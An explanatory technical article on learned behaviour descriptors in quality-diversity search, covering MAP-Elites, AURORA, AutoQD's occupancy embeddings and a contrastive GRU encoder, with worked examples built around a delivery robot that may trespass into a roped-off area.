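# Learned behaviour descriptors in quality-diversity search, and their use in evaluating agents

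## What is a behaviour descriptor, and why does a search over policies need one?

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return a large collection of solutions instead of a single best one. Each solution should perform well and work differently from the others. The methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the better copies. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) lists robot locomotion, game levels and protein design among the applications. To tell whether two solutions work in the same way, the search needs a measurement of behaviour that is separate from performance. This measurement is called the behaviour descriptor, and it is a short vector of numbers. Researchers wrote descriptors by hand for years, but since 2019 some have used neural networks to learn them from recorded behaviour.

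### Policies, rollouts and scores

When the solutions are agents, the search runs over policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action from the state it is in. Running a policy for one episode produces a rollout, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Each step earns a reward, and the sum of the rewards along a rollout is its return. Chance can make one rollout of a policy differ from the next, so the usual score is the expected return:

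J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t and E is the average over rollouts. Many papers also give later rewards less weight, and papers on evolution call the score "fitness".

Suppose two delivery robots have to cross a hall to a charging dock. The reward is 1 for arriving, minus 0.01 for every second taken. Both robots arrive after 20 seconds, so both score 0.80. The first drives around a roped-off area where people are working. The second drives more slowly, straight through the area, and spends 8 of its 20 seconds inside the ropes. A descriptor that measures the share of the episode spent inside the ropes gives 0 for the first robot and 0.4 for the second. A descriptor that records only the final position gives the dock's coordinates for both, so, like the score, it doesn't distinguish them.

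*Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a solution's score, which measures how well it solves the problem, from its descriptor, which describes how it does so. *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2022) defines both the score and the descriptor of a policy as expected values over the policy's rollouts. The goal of the search is to find the highest-scoring policy for each possible descriptor value.

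### Novelty search

The idea of steering a search by behaviour began as a remedy for misleading scores. A score that rewards closeness to a goal can draw a search into a dead end, and in a maze the dead end is a real one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through two mazes with cul-de-sacs that stopped just short of the goal. One version of the search favoured networks that finished near the goal. The other, novelty search, ignored the goal and favoured networks that finished somewhere new. It computed the novelty of a network x as

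ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The search scored the novelty of a network x as the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours μᵢ, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier networks that had been novel when they were found. It measured distance between the networks' descriptors, which were the robot's final positions.

On the easier maze, novelty search and goal-driven search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations (18,274 on average, against 56,334). On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, goal-driven search in 3, and random selection in 4.

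This result depends on the descriptor as well as on diversity. Final position is unusually helpful in a maze, because a search that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually stop at the exit. *Quality Diversity* (2016) also tested a descriptor without that property, the compass direction that the robot mostly faced in each fifth of the episode. On two larger mazes, every search that used only facing direction made less progress than the plain goal-driven search, while every search that used final position made more. So besides sorting the results, the descriptor determines much of what the search can find.

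Novelty search also has no standard of quality. A walking robot that falls over in a new way is rewarded as much as one that takes its first step. To address this, Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search with local competition, also in 2011, in which a candidate competes on score only against its nearest neighbours in descriptor space. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, described its first application, to virtual creatures. The descriptor consisted of height, mass and number of active joints, and the score was walking speed. The final population held 1,000 different species, ranging from slow, massive quadrupeds to light one-legged hoppers. Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015), in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, named this kind of search "quality diversity".

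### The MAP-Elites loop

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, which became one of the most widely used. The user chooses the dimensions of the descriptor and cuts each into intervals, which yields a grid of cells. The grid is the archive, the stored collection of policies. Each cell holds at most one policy, the best one found so far with that behaviour. The algorithm starts from a batch of random policies and then repeats five steps:

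1. Select a filled cell at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Copy the policy in it and mutate the copy, for instance by adding small random numbers to the network's weights.
3. Run the copy in the environment and record its score.
4. Compute its descriptor from the same run and look up the matching cell.
5. Insert the copy if the cell is empty. If the cell is full, replace the occupant only if the copy scores higher, and otherwise discard the copy.

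The charging-dock task makes a small worked case. Let the descriptor have two numbers, the share of time inside the ropes and the share of time in contact with a wall, and cut each into thirds. After some iterations the archive might hold five policies, with these scores:

| | Inside ropes: 0 to ⅓ | ⅓ to ⅔ | ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall contact: 0 to ⅓ | 0.80 | 0.75 | empty |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | 0.62 | empty | empty |
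| ⅔ to 1 | 0.40 | empty | 0.30 |

The algorithm selects the policy with score 0.62 and mutates a copy of it. The mutated copy is the trespassing robot, which scores 0.80 and has descriptor (0.40, 0.10). It replaces the policy in the top middle cell, which scores 0.75. It isn't compared with its parent or with the robot that doesn't trespass, because they are in other cells. Suppose the next copy scores only 0.10, with descriptor (0.50, 0.50). The algorithm adds it to the archive because the centre cell is empty, even though every other policy there scores higher. A third copy scores 0.79 and falls in the top left cell. Only two policies in the archive score higher, but one of them is in that cell, so the algorithm discards the copy.

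Keeping the poor policy in the centre also helps the search, because a weak policy can have strong descendants elsewhere in the grid. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of the best solutions in one of their experiments and found that most had parents nearby in the grid, but that whole lineages often passed through distant regions. For a similar reason, TeLAPA, the system in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), stores archives of policies so that an agent learning one task after another has several starting points for the next.

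The best-known early archive stored gaits for a six-legged robot. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) described each gait by the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, the archive had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million evaluations in simulation, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, it held roughly 13,000 gaits. When the researchers then damaged the real robot, it tried gaits from the archive and typically found a working one in about a minute.

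Some cells stay empty in almost any run. Mouret and Clune pointed out that a cell may be empty because no policy has that behaviour or because the search failed to find one, and the empty cell alone is not enough to determine which. Guesses can be wrong, as with the six-legged robot. Its designers assumed that nothing could fill the cell in which none of its six feet ever touches the ground. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

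### The QD score

A single policy has a score, and an archive needs one too. The usual choice is the QD score, the sum of the scores of all policies in the archive:

QD score = Σ J(π), over every π in the archive

In the worked case, the sum starts at 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.62 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 2.87. The trespassing robot raises it to 2.92, and the poor policy in the centre raises it to 3.02. The third copy doesn't change it. The sum grows when a better policy replaces the one in a filled cell, or when a policy with a positive score fills an empty cell. If scores can be negative, filling a cell can lower the sum, so the scores must first be shifted so that none are negative.

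The QD score combines how many cells are filled with how well the policies in them perform. Three policies that score 1.0 and ten that score 0.3 give the same QD score, so papers usually also report coverage, the share of cells filled. Coverage alone is misleading too. On the smallest maze in *Quality Diversity*, with 1,024 cells and a maximum of 1,000 points in each, most MAP-Elites runs that used facing direction as the descriptor scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 points. Three runs scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 even though they had filled every cell, many of them with robots that drove around inside the first trap.

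A QD score is also meaningful only relative to its descriptor. An archive over final positions divides up behaviour differently from one over foot contacts, so their QD scores are not comparable. The maze study therefore computed every QD score on facing direction, whichever descriptor had guided the search.

### Fixed grids and unstructured archives

A grid is fast because one lookup finds the only policy that a new policy has to beat. But the user must set the grid's limits and intervals before the search begins, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With five intervals per dimension, six dimensions give 15,625 cells and twelve give about 244 million. Batra, Tjanaka and colleagues (2024) note in *Quality Diversity for Robot Learning* that one remedy is to divide the space into a fixed number of irregular regions, though the archive still needs hundreds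 or thousands of policies.

The borders between cells are also arbitrary. In the charging-dock grid, two policies that spend 30% and 36% of their time inside the ropes behave almost alike, but the search keeps both because they fall into different cells. Two policies at 0% and 32% share a cell, so the search keeps only one of them.

An unstructured archive stores policies as points in descriptor space, kept a minimum distance l apart, rather than in cells. With l = 0.1 and equal wall contact, the policies at 30% and 36% would compete for one place, while those at 0% and 32% would both stay. The method needs only a way to measure distance, so nobody has to know the shape or limits of the space in advance.

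Replacement is difficult in an unstructured archive. Under an early rule, a new policy replaced its nearest neighbour whenever it scored higher. If high scores are easier to reach in the middle of the space, policies near the edge are then replaced one after another by slightly better ones further in, and the archive shrinks towards the centre. Cully and Demiris called this erosion. Under their own rule, a new policy more than a distance l from every stored policy is added automatically. A closer one can only replace its nearest neighbour, and only if it is more than l from the second nearest. It must also improve the archive. It can be slightly worse in score or novelty, but only if its relative gain in the other is larger than the loss. With this rule, their unstructured archives were similar to grids in coverage and quality.

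### Descriptors written by hand, and what they miss

One common hand-written descriptor is final position, which Lim and colleagues used for all three of their navigation tasks. Another is the share of time each foot touches the ground, which separates walking from hopping and jumping. Both take little computation and are easy to interpret.

Final position also captures little of an agent's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley wrote of their maze descriptor that "the method of traversal is ignored", which suited them because they wanted a robot that reached the exit and did not care how. If a descriptor records only where an agent can get to, a collection of thousands of policies may also be unnecessary. Batra and colleagues trained one policy to reach any nearby spot and paired it with a standard route planner. The combination reached 54% of the cells in a maze archive, against 46% for the best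 quality-diversity method they tested.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis named two general weaknesses of hand-written descriptors. Writing one takes expert knowledge of the domain, and more of it as tasks grow more complex. The archive can also vary only along dimensions that somebody chose beforehand. Elbow-walking surprised the researchers who discovered it, but they had chosen the dimensions of the archive it appeared in. The trespassing robot is a worse case. In an archive over final positions, both delivery robots belong in the same cell with the same score, so MAP-Elites keeps whichever it found first, and a reader of that archive might never learn that the other existed.

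There is some evidence that the choice of descriptor matters less than this suggests. Cully and colleagues repeated their damage experiments with other descriptors, including sets of six drawn at random from 63 candidates, and the results hardly changed. But their robot needed only some working gait, and almost any varied collection will contain one. Someone who wants to know whether an agent ever enters a forbidden area needs a descriptor that distinguishes behaviours that enter it from those that don't.

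Language models can now do part of the work of writing a descriptor. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to propose four moments in a simulation, such as the first contact between gripper and object, and then to write the code that extracts the descriptor's values at those moments. This saves expert labour but does less to address the second weakness, because the dimensions still come from a list drawn up before the search has produced any behaviour.

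A learned descriptor comes from the behaviour itself. An encoder is a network that turns a rollout, or part of one, into a vector called the rollout's embedding, and the space of embeddings is the latent space. Training places similar rollouts close together in that space, so distances in it can replace distances between hand-picked measurements. AURORA, which *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) introduced, obtained its descriptors by compressing sensory data, and AutoQD computes them from how often a policy visits each state and action. An unstructured archive suits a latent space well because the space has no natural borders, and AURORA uses one, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes. Learned descriptors are harder to interpret than hand-picked ones such as "40% of the time inside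 the ropes", because someone has to watch the rollouts that produced a latent coordinate of 0.4 to find out what it means.

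## How can a descriptor be learned without contrastive training?

An autoencoder can learn a descriptor from recorded behaviour without labels. One neural network, the encoder, compresses a long record, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, into a short code. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs an approximation of the record from that code. The two networks are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the record and its reconstruction. The code then serves as the behaviour descriptor. AURORA works this way, while AutoQD computes its descriptors without training a network.

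### AURORA's alternation of search and training

An autoencoder needs examples, and a new search has none, so AURORA collects its own. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe two alternating phases:

1. During search, AURORA selects, copies, mutates and runs policies as other quality-diversity methods do. Each run returns raw sensor data, and the current encoder turns the data into a descriptor.
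2. During training, the autoencoder learns from the sensor data of every policy in the archive. AURORA then recomputes all the stored descriptors, because each update changes the latent space.

Training takes place at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on. The gaps grow because the archive changes more slowly as the search goes on. Each round starts from the weights of the previous one.

Grillotti and Cully tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each variant:

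| Task | What the encoder receives | Hand-written descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a maze | Image of the maze at the end (12,288 numbers) | Robot's final position |
| Six-legged robot | Image from above after three seconds (12,288 numbers) | Robot's final position |
| Robot arm pushing an air-hockey puck | 50 successive puck positions (100 numbers) | Puck's final position |

With a code of ten numbers, AURORA covered nearly as many final positions as the same search with the hand-written descriptor. In air hockey its policies scored lower, but they sent the puck to the same spot along more varied paths, a difference that final position doesn't record. In some runs, AURORA found how to roll the six-legged robot onto its back.

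The images still reflected the designers' choices of camera angle and of using only the last moment. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022) removed these choices by giving the encoder the six-legged robot's entire three-second trajectory. The trajectory consisted of 12 joint angles and six numbers for the body's position and orientation, recorded ten times a second, for a total of 540 numbers. The paper compared AURORA with three searches that used hand-written descriptors: final position, the share of time each foot touched the ground, and the body's final yaw and roll angles.

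On each of these descriptors, the search designed for it covered more than AURORA did, but AURORA covered at least as much as the searches designed for the other descriptors. For example, AURORA found behaviours that put the robot on its back, while the searches on final position and foot contact never did. Trading some coverage on each descriptor for breadth across all three is worthwhile mainly when nobody knows in advance which one will matter.

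Another variant processes the trajectory with an LSTM, a network that takes in a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis trace this variant to *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022). *Neuroevolution* compared AURORA with MAP-Elites on seven control tasks, and MAP-Elites, which used hand-written descriptors, had the higher QD score on five of them. On the task where the four-legged Ant robot had to run forward, the median scores over five seeds were 908,000 for MAP-Elites and 582,000 for AURORA.

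### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The 2022 paper by Grillotti and Cully justifies reconstruction with an argument about entropy, a measure of how varied a set of outcomes is. If s is a trajectory and b its code, then

H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b)

The search raises H(b), the variety of the codes, while training lowers H(s | b), the variety in the trajectories that the codes don't capture. Since H(s), the total variety of the trajectories, is never smaller than H(b), spreading out the codes guarantees that the trajectories vary to some degree. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis object that the analysis assumes discrete states and doesn't formally connect varied trajectories with varied policies.

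The argument also relies on the assumption that all variety is equally valuable. Suppose that an encoder receives the position of a delivery robot at every step on its way to the charging dock. One robot passes 5 cm outside the ropes and another 5 cm inside. Their records differ by 10 cm at each step along the ropes, while two permitted routes on opposite sides of the hall differ by metres. An autoencoder with a short code can give the first two robots almost the same code, with a few centimetres of error, and use its capacity to distinguish the permitted routes. If the record is a camera image, part of the code may represent a moving shadow that has nothing to do with the robot.

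Experiments with the six-legged robot give some evidence of this. Grillotti and Cully found that a code of two numbers produced as wide a range of final positions as longer codes, but a narrower range of final body orientations. The images showed both position and orientation, but the shorter code captured less of the orientation.

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful distances either, because a decoder can rebuild its inputs even when similar inputs have distant codes. In the maze, the image contained no more information than the robot's final position, yet with a two-number code, some policies that stopped close together had codes far apart. Training a new encoder on the same final archive gave a more orderly latent space, which suggests that the gradual training partly caused the disorder.

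*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) extends AURORA by specifying which behaviours matter. Another approach uses training on triplets of rollouts instead of reconstruction.

### Discrete codes and other variants

An autoencoder can also produce the cells of the archive. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) uses an autoencoder that replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. Each entry becomes a cell, so the archive works like a MAP-Elites grid whose cells adapt to the behaviour seen so far. MAP-Elites with hand-written descriptors had the best QD score in an open room, but the codebook method scored best in an L-shaped room, where much of a hand-drawn grid is unreachable.

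The same study casts some doubt on AURORA's reliability. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis could not exactly reproduce the earlier maze results, even though they used its published settings and consulted its authors. AURORA covered far more of the L-shaped room after they confined its latent space to a fixed range and, in the early iterations, let new policies replace old ones regardless of score.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder's latent space to train a real four-legged robot from five hours of data. It describes a behaviour by the average latent code of the states the policy visits. When the robot was damaged, the method did better than two baselines in 3 of 5 real scenarios and 5 of 9 simulated ones.

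A latent space can be used for search without supplying the descriptor. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, search the latent space of a pretrained model for new policies but still sort them by predefined descriptors. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the risk of predefined descriptors, which produced differences mostly in presentation rather than strategy when applied to language models.

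### Describing a policy by where it spends its time

AutoQD starts from the occupancy measure, which gives the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

P is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Without discounting, the delivery robot that trespasses for 8 of its 20 seconds has 40% of its occupancy inside the ropes, and the other robot has none.

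If the agent sees the full state and has no memory, its occupancy measure determines its policy in every state it reaches. A robot that spends 3% of its time turning left at a junction and 1% turning right turns left there three times out of four.

This correspondence does not always hold for agents with memory. Suppose one robot tosses a coin at the start of an episode to decide which way to turn at a junction, and turns that way on every visit, while another tosses a coin at each visit. Both turn left half the time on average, so their occupancy measures can be identical even though their individual rollouts look quite different.

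The occupancy measure can serve as a descriptor without any learning. In *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, Feiden and Garcke (2025) divided the space of states and actions into bins, ran each policy once and recorded the share of steps in each bin. On four walking and maze tasks, the best policies they found were competitive with those found using custom descriptors. They note that such a descriptor loses the order of events.

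### AutoQD's policy embedding

AutoQD avoids bins. It compares occupancy measures by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the distance between the average features of two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖E_P[φ(x)] − E_Q[φ(y)]‖

Here φ is a function that turns a state and action into a list of features. AutoQD bases it on the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But the exact feature list is infinitely long, so AutoQD approximates it with D random Fourier features:

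φ(s, a) = √(2/D) · [cos(w₁·x + b₁), …, cos(w_D·x + b_D)]

The vector x concatenates the state and the action. AutoQD draws each wᵢ from a normal distribution with variance 1/σ² and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2π, so each feature is a wave over x with a random direction, frequency and offset. Nearby inputs get similar values on most waves, while distant inputs get similar values only by chance. The dot product of two feature vectors therefore approximates the kernel.

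The embedding of a policy is the discounted average of these features over the steps of n rollouts:

ψ(π) = (1/n) · Σⱼ (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · φ(sₜʲ, aₜʲ)

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis used 100 features, five rollouts and γ = 0.999. The waves stay fixed throughout the search.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns embeddings φ₁ and φ₂, each an average over n independent state-action pairs from a policy's occupancy measure. For any tolerance ε, it states that

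Pr[ | ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ − MMD(ρ₁, ρ₂) | ≥ ¾ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−ncε²) + O( (1/ε²) · exp(−Dε² / (64(d + 2))) ) + 6·exp(−nε²/8)

The left side is the probability that the distance between two embeddings misses the true MMD by at least ¾ε. Three sources of error make up the right side:

- 2·exp(−ncε²) covers chance variation in the embeddings, which come from a finite sample. The constant c is positive.
- The term with D covers the use of D random waves in place of the exact kernel. The number d is the length of the state-action vector, so D has to grow only in proportion to d.
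- 6·exp(−nε²/8) covers the gap between the average kernel values in the sample and their true expected values.

The published proof has a flaw in its last step. It first bounds |a² − b²| by 3ε, where a is the embedding distance and b is the MMD, then uses |a² − b²| ≤ 4|a − b| to conclude that |a − b| is small. But that inequality gives only a lower bound on |a − b|. The inequality |a − b|² ≤ |a² − b²| corrects the step and yields the same probabilities, with √(3ε) in place of ¾ε. The embedding distances still converge to the MMD, but the guarantee is weaker because halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of 4.

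The theorem assumes independent pairs, while AutoQD averages over all the steps of each rollout. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis show that this adds an error that also shrinks exponentially with n. Stopping the rollouts at step T adds an error of at most 2√2·γᵀ. For γ = 0.999 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 1.04, which is large because the MMD can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. With five rollouts, the term 6·exp(−nε²/8) alone is above 1 unless ε is greater than about 1.7. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee with ample data, but not at the sizes used in the experiments.

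The justification for those sizes is empirical. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, QD scores were 59,900 with two rollouts per policy, 60,900 with five and 61,200 with ten. Even ten features gave competitive results.

### From 100 numbers to four

A grid over 100 dimensions would have far too many cells, so AutoQD reduces each embedding to four numbers. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. AutoQD's version has three steps:

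1. Rescale the scores in the archive to run from 0 to 1, raise any value below 1/m to 1/m, where m is the number of policies, and divide by the total to get weights.
2. Run PCA on the weighted embeddings and keep the four strongest directions, so that differences among good policies count for most.
3. Stretch each direction so that the middle 90% of policies lie between −1 and 1. The grid extends a little further, from −1.2 to 1.2.

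AutoQD computes the descriptor with a linear formula, desc(π) = Aψ(π) + b. It recomputes A and b at iterations 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300 of a 500-iteration search.

Weighting by score can make the descriptor less useful. If the best early policies merely avoid falling over, it will mostly measure different ways of staying upright. In a test on Walker2d with eight seeds per version, the weighting made no significant difference, and the mean QD score was 177,400 with or without it.

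### Results on six control tasks

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared AutoQD with five baselines on six simulated robots, with three seeds each. One baseline searched on hand-written descriptors, mostly the share of time each foot touches the ground. Two were versions of AURORA. The others, DvD-ES and SMERL, trained ten policies or skills to be both good and different. The table gives mean QD scores in units of 10,000, all measured on the hand-written descriptors:

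| Task | AutoQD | Hand-written | AURORA | LSTM AURORA | DvD-ES | SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

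AutoQD had the highest QD score on every task. DvD-ES and SMERL were at a disadvantage because, with ten policies each, they could fill at most ten cells. More surprisingly, AutoQD also beat the search that used the hand-written descriptors directly. On Ant, it filled 2,046 cells of the grid defined by those descriptors, while that search filled 918.

Part of AutoQD's margin over the search with hand-written descriptors may come from the optimiser. On BipedalWalker, the best policy from that search had a return of 7, against 239 for AutoQD. But PGA-ME, a gradient-based method, reached 332 with the same hand-written descriptors, so the descriptors themselves did not prevent good walking.

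The study also measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different policies a collection contains. It starts from a matrix of pairwise similarities between 0 and 1. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, scaled to add up to 1, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A collection of n identical policies scores 1, and n completely dissimilar ones score n. Two policies with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. A quality-weighted version multiplies this number by the policies' average quality score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

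On Ant, the Vendi score was 72.4 for AutoQD, 39.5 for the search with hand-written descriptors and 1.1 for AURORA, whose archive effectively contained about one behaviour. But this score favours AutoQD, because it measures similarity with the same kind of occupancy embedding that AutoQD uses to spread policies out, although with a separate and larger set of random waves. The QD scores in the table are better evidence, because they are based on the hand-written descriptors, which AutoQD never used during its search.

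Even with that advantage, AutoQD trailed on two tasks. On HalfCheetah, AURORA had the higher Vendi score (5.8 against 5.3) and quality-weighted score (2.4 against 1.4). AutoQD's policies there were varied but slow, and many slid along the ground. On Walker2d, the hand-written search led on both the Vendi score (10.2 against 8.4) and the quality-weighted score (9.1 against 7.2). AutoQD had concentrated on movements of the lowest joints and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that stable, easily found movements dominated the four-number descriptor early on and limited later exploration.

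The 65-fold gap between AutoQD and AURORA on Ant is not a reliable measure of how much better occupancy is than reconstruction as a basis for descriptors. The AURORA baseline encoded only the last state of each rollout and used a fixed grid instead of the original's unstructured archive. It reached 3% of the QD score of the search with hand-written descriptors, and the LSTM version reached 11%. In *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, which used a different optimiser and training budget, AURORA reached 64% of the MAP-Elites score on a forward-running Ant task.

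## How does a contrastive encoder turn a rollout into a few numbers?

A contrastive encoder also compresses a rollout into a short vector, but it learns by comparing inputs instead of reconstructing them with a decoder. Training moves the embeddings of two inputs closer together if they should count as alike (a positive pair) and further apart if they should count as different (a negative pair).

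A contrastive encoder may keep different details from an autoencoder. An autoencoder can miss the difference between a delivery robot just outside the ropes and one just inside. If the two rollouts form a negative pair, contrastive training pushes their embeddings apart, provided that the input records the difference. But the encoder can leave out even a large detail if it doesn't help to match positive pairs or separate negative ones.

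TeLAPA, which stores an archive of policies for each task an agent learns, uses an encoder of this kind. According to *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, TeLAPA uses the encoder only to compare policies. It measures their quality by the environment's reward, and the contrastive loss never updates a policy.

### From grid steps to eight numbers

TeLAPA's main experiments use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent walks around, picks up objects and opens doors. The encoder does not receive the agent's own observations. Instead, TeLAPA logs 11 numbers at every step, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows one step by an agent that has picked up a key in an 8-by-8 grid, assuming a limit of 640 steps and seven actions numbered 0 to 6:

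| Feature | Raw value | Logged value |
|---|---|---|
| Column | 3, on a scale of 0 to 7 | 0.43 |
| Row | 5, on a scale of 0 to 7 | 0.71 |
| Direction faced | 2, on a scale of 0 to 3 | 0.67 |
| Time | step 64 of 640 | 0.10 |
| Action | 2, on a scale of 0 to 6 | 0.33 |
| Has had a key | yes | 1 |
| Has had a ball, has had a box, door opened, box toggled, object delivered | no | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The last six features are "sticky" flags, which stay at 1 for the rest of the episode once the event has happened. An 80-step rollout therefore becomes a grid of 80 × 11 = 880 numbers. TeLAPA cuts rollouts off at 256 steps and pads shorter ones with empty steps. The encoder then works in three stages:

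1. A small two-layer network processes the 11 numbers of each step separately and produces a vector of learned features.
2. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network with a memory, takes in these vectors in order. Its memory after the last step summarises the rollout.
3. Another two-layer network, the projection head, turns that memory into eight numbers, which are the embedding.

At each step, a GRU mixes its old memory with new content. In its standard form, the update is

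hₜ = (1 − uₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ ⊙ cₜ

Here hₜ is the memory after step t, cₜ is the proposed new content, and uₜ is a gate with values between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying vectors element by element. The network computes cₜ and uₜ from the current step and the previous memory. After 20 steps, 12% of an old value remains if its gate stays at 0.1, compared with 82% if the gate stays at 0.01. By learning when to open and close its gates, the GRU can keep information about an early event through a long walk.

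The GRU processes the steps in order, so its embedding can distinguish an agent that explores the left side of a room and then the right from one that explores the right side first. An undiscounted occupancy measure cannot make this distinction.

### Two views of the same rollout

TeLAPA makes each positive pair by altering one rollout in two different ways, although positive pairs can also come from other sources, such as two rollouts of the same policy. The altered versions are called views. To make one, TeLAPA applies three random operations:

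1. It crops the rollout to a continuous stretch of at least 60% of its length. Every permitted length is equally likely, and so is every starting point for that length.
2. It sets some of the 11 features to zero. The choice of features stays the same at every step of the view.
3. It adds a small amount of independent random noise to every number.

Suppose a log of the trespassing delivery robot has 20 steps, one per second, and the robot is inside the ropes from second 7 to second 14. Each view contains between 12 and 20 consecutive steps. One view might cover seconds 1 to 12 and the other seconds 6 to 20. Any such view contains at least six of the eight seconds inside the ropes, so an encoder can represent the trespass and still give both views similar embeddings.

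The views define what the encoder should treat as unimportant. Cropping makes the exact beginning and end matter less, masking discourages dependence on any single feature, and noise discourages dependence on tiny numerical differences. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* says the aim is to capture stable structure instead of fitting the exact details of each step. It does not test the three operations separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

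### The InfoNCE loss

Training uses a batch of B rollouts, with two views of each. The InfoNCE loss trains the encoder to match the first view of a rollout to its second view, chosen from the second views of all B rollouts. The other B − 1 second views form negative pairs with the first view.

Let zᵢ⁽¹⁾ and zᵢ⁽²⁾ be the embeddings of the two views of rollout i. Dividing each by its length gives z̄ᵢ⁽¹⁾ and z̄ᵢ⁽²⁾, which have length 1. The scaled similarity between the first view of rollout i and the second view of rollout j is

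sᵢⱼ = (z̄ᵢ⁽¹⁾ · z̄ⱼ⁽²⁾) / τ

The dot product is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The symmetric InfoNCE loss is

L = −(1/2B) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

Both sums run from 1 to B, and log is the natural logarithm. The first fraction is the probability of picking the correct second view for a given first view. The second fraction is the same probability with the views swapped. Averaging the two directions makes the loss symmetric.

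Take a batch of three rollouts and work out the first direction for one of them. Suppose its first view has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its own second view, 0.6 with the second view of rollout B and −0.2 with that of rollout C. With a temperature of 0.15, the calculation is:

| Second view | Cosine similarity | Divided by 0.15 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.9 | 6.00 | 403.4 | 0.880 |
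| Rollout B | 0.6 | 4.00 | 54.6 | 0.119 |
| Rollout C | −0.2 | −1.33 | 0.3 | 0.001 |

The exponentials add up to 458.3, so the matching view gets a probability of 403.4 / 458.3 ≈ 0.88. The loss in this direction is −log 0.88 ≈ 0.13. If all three similarities were equal, each view would get a probability of one third, and the loss would be log 3 ≈ 1.10.

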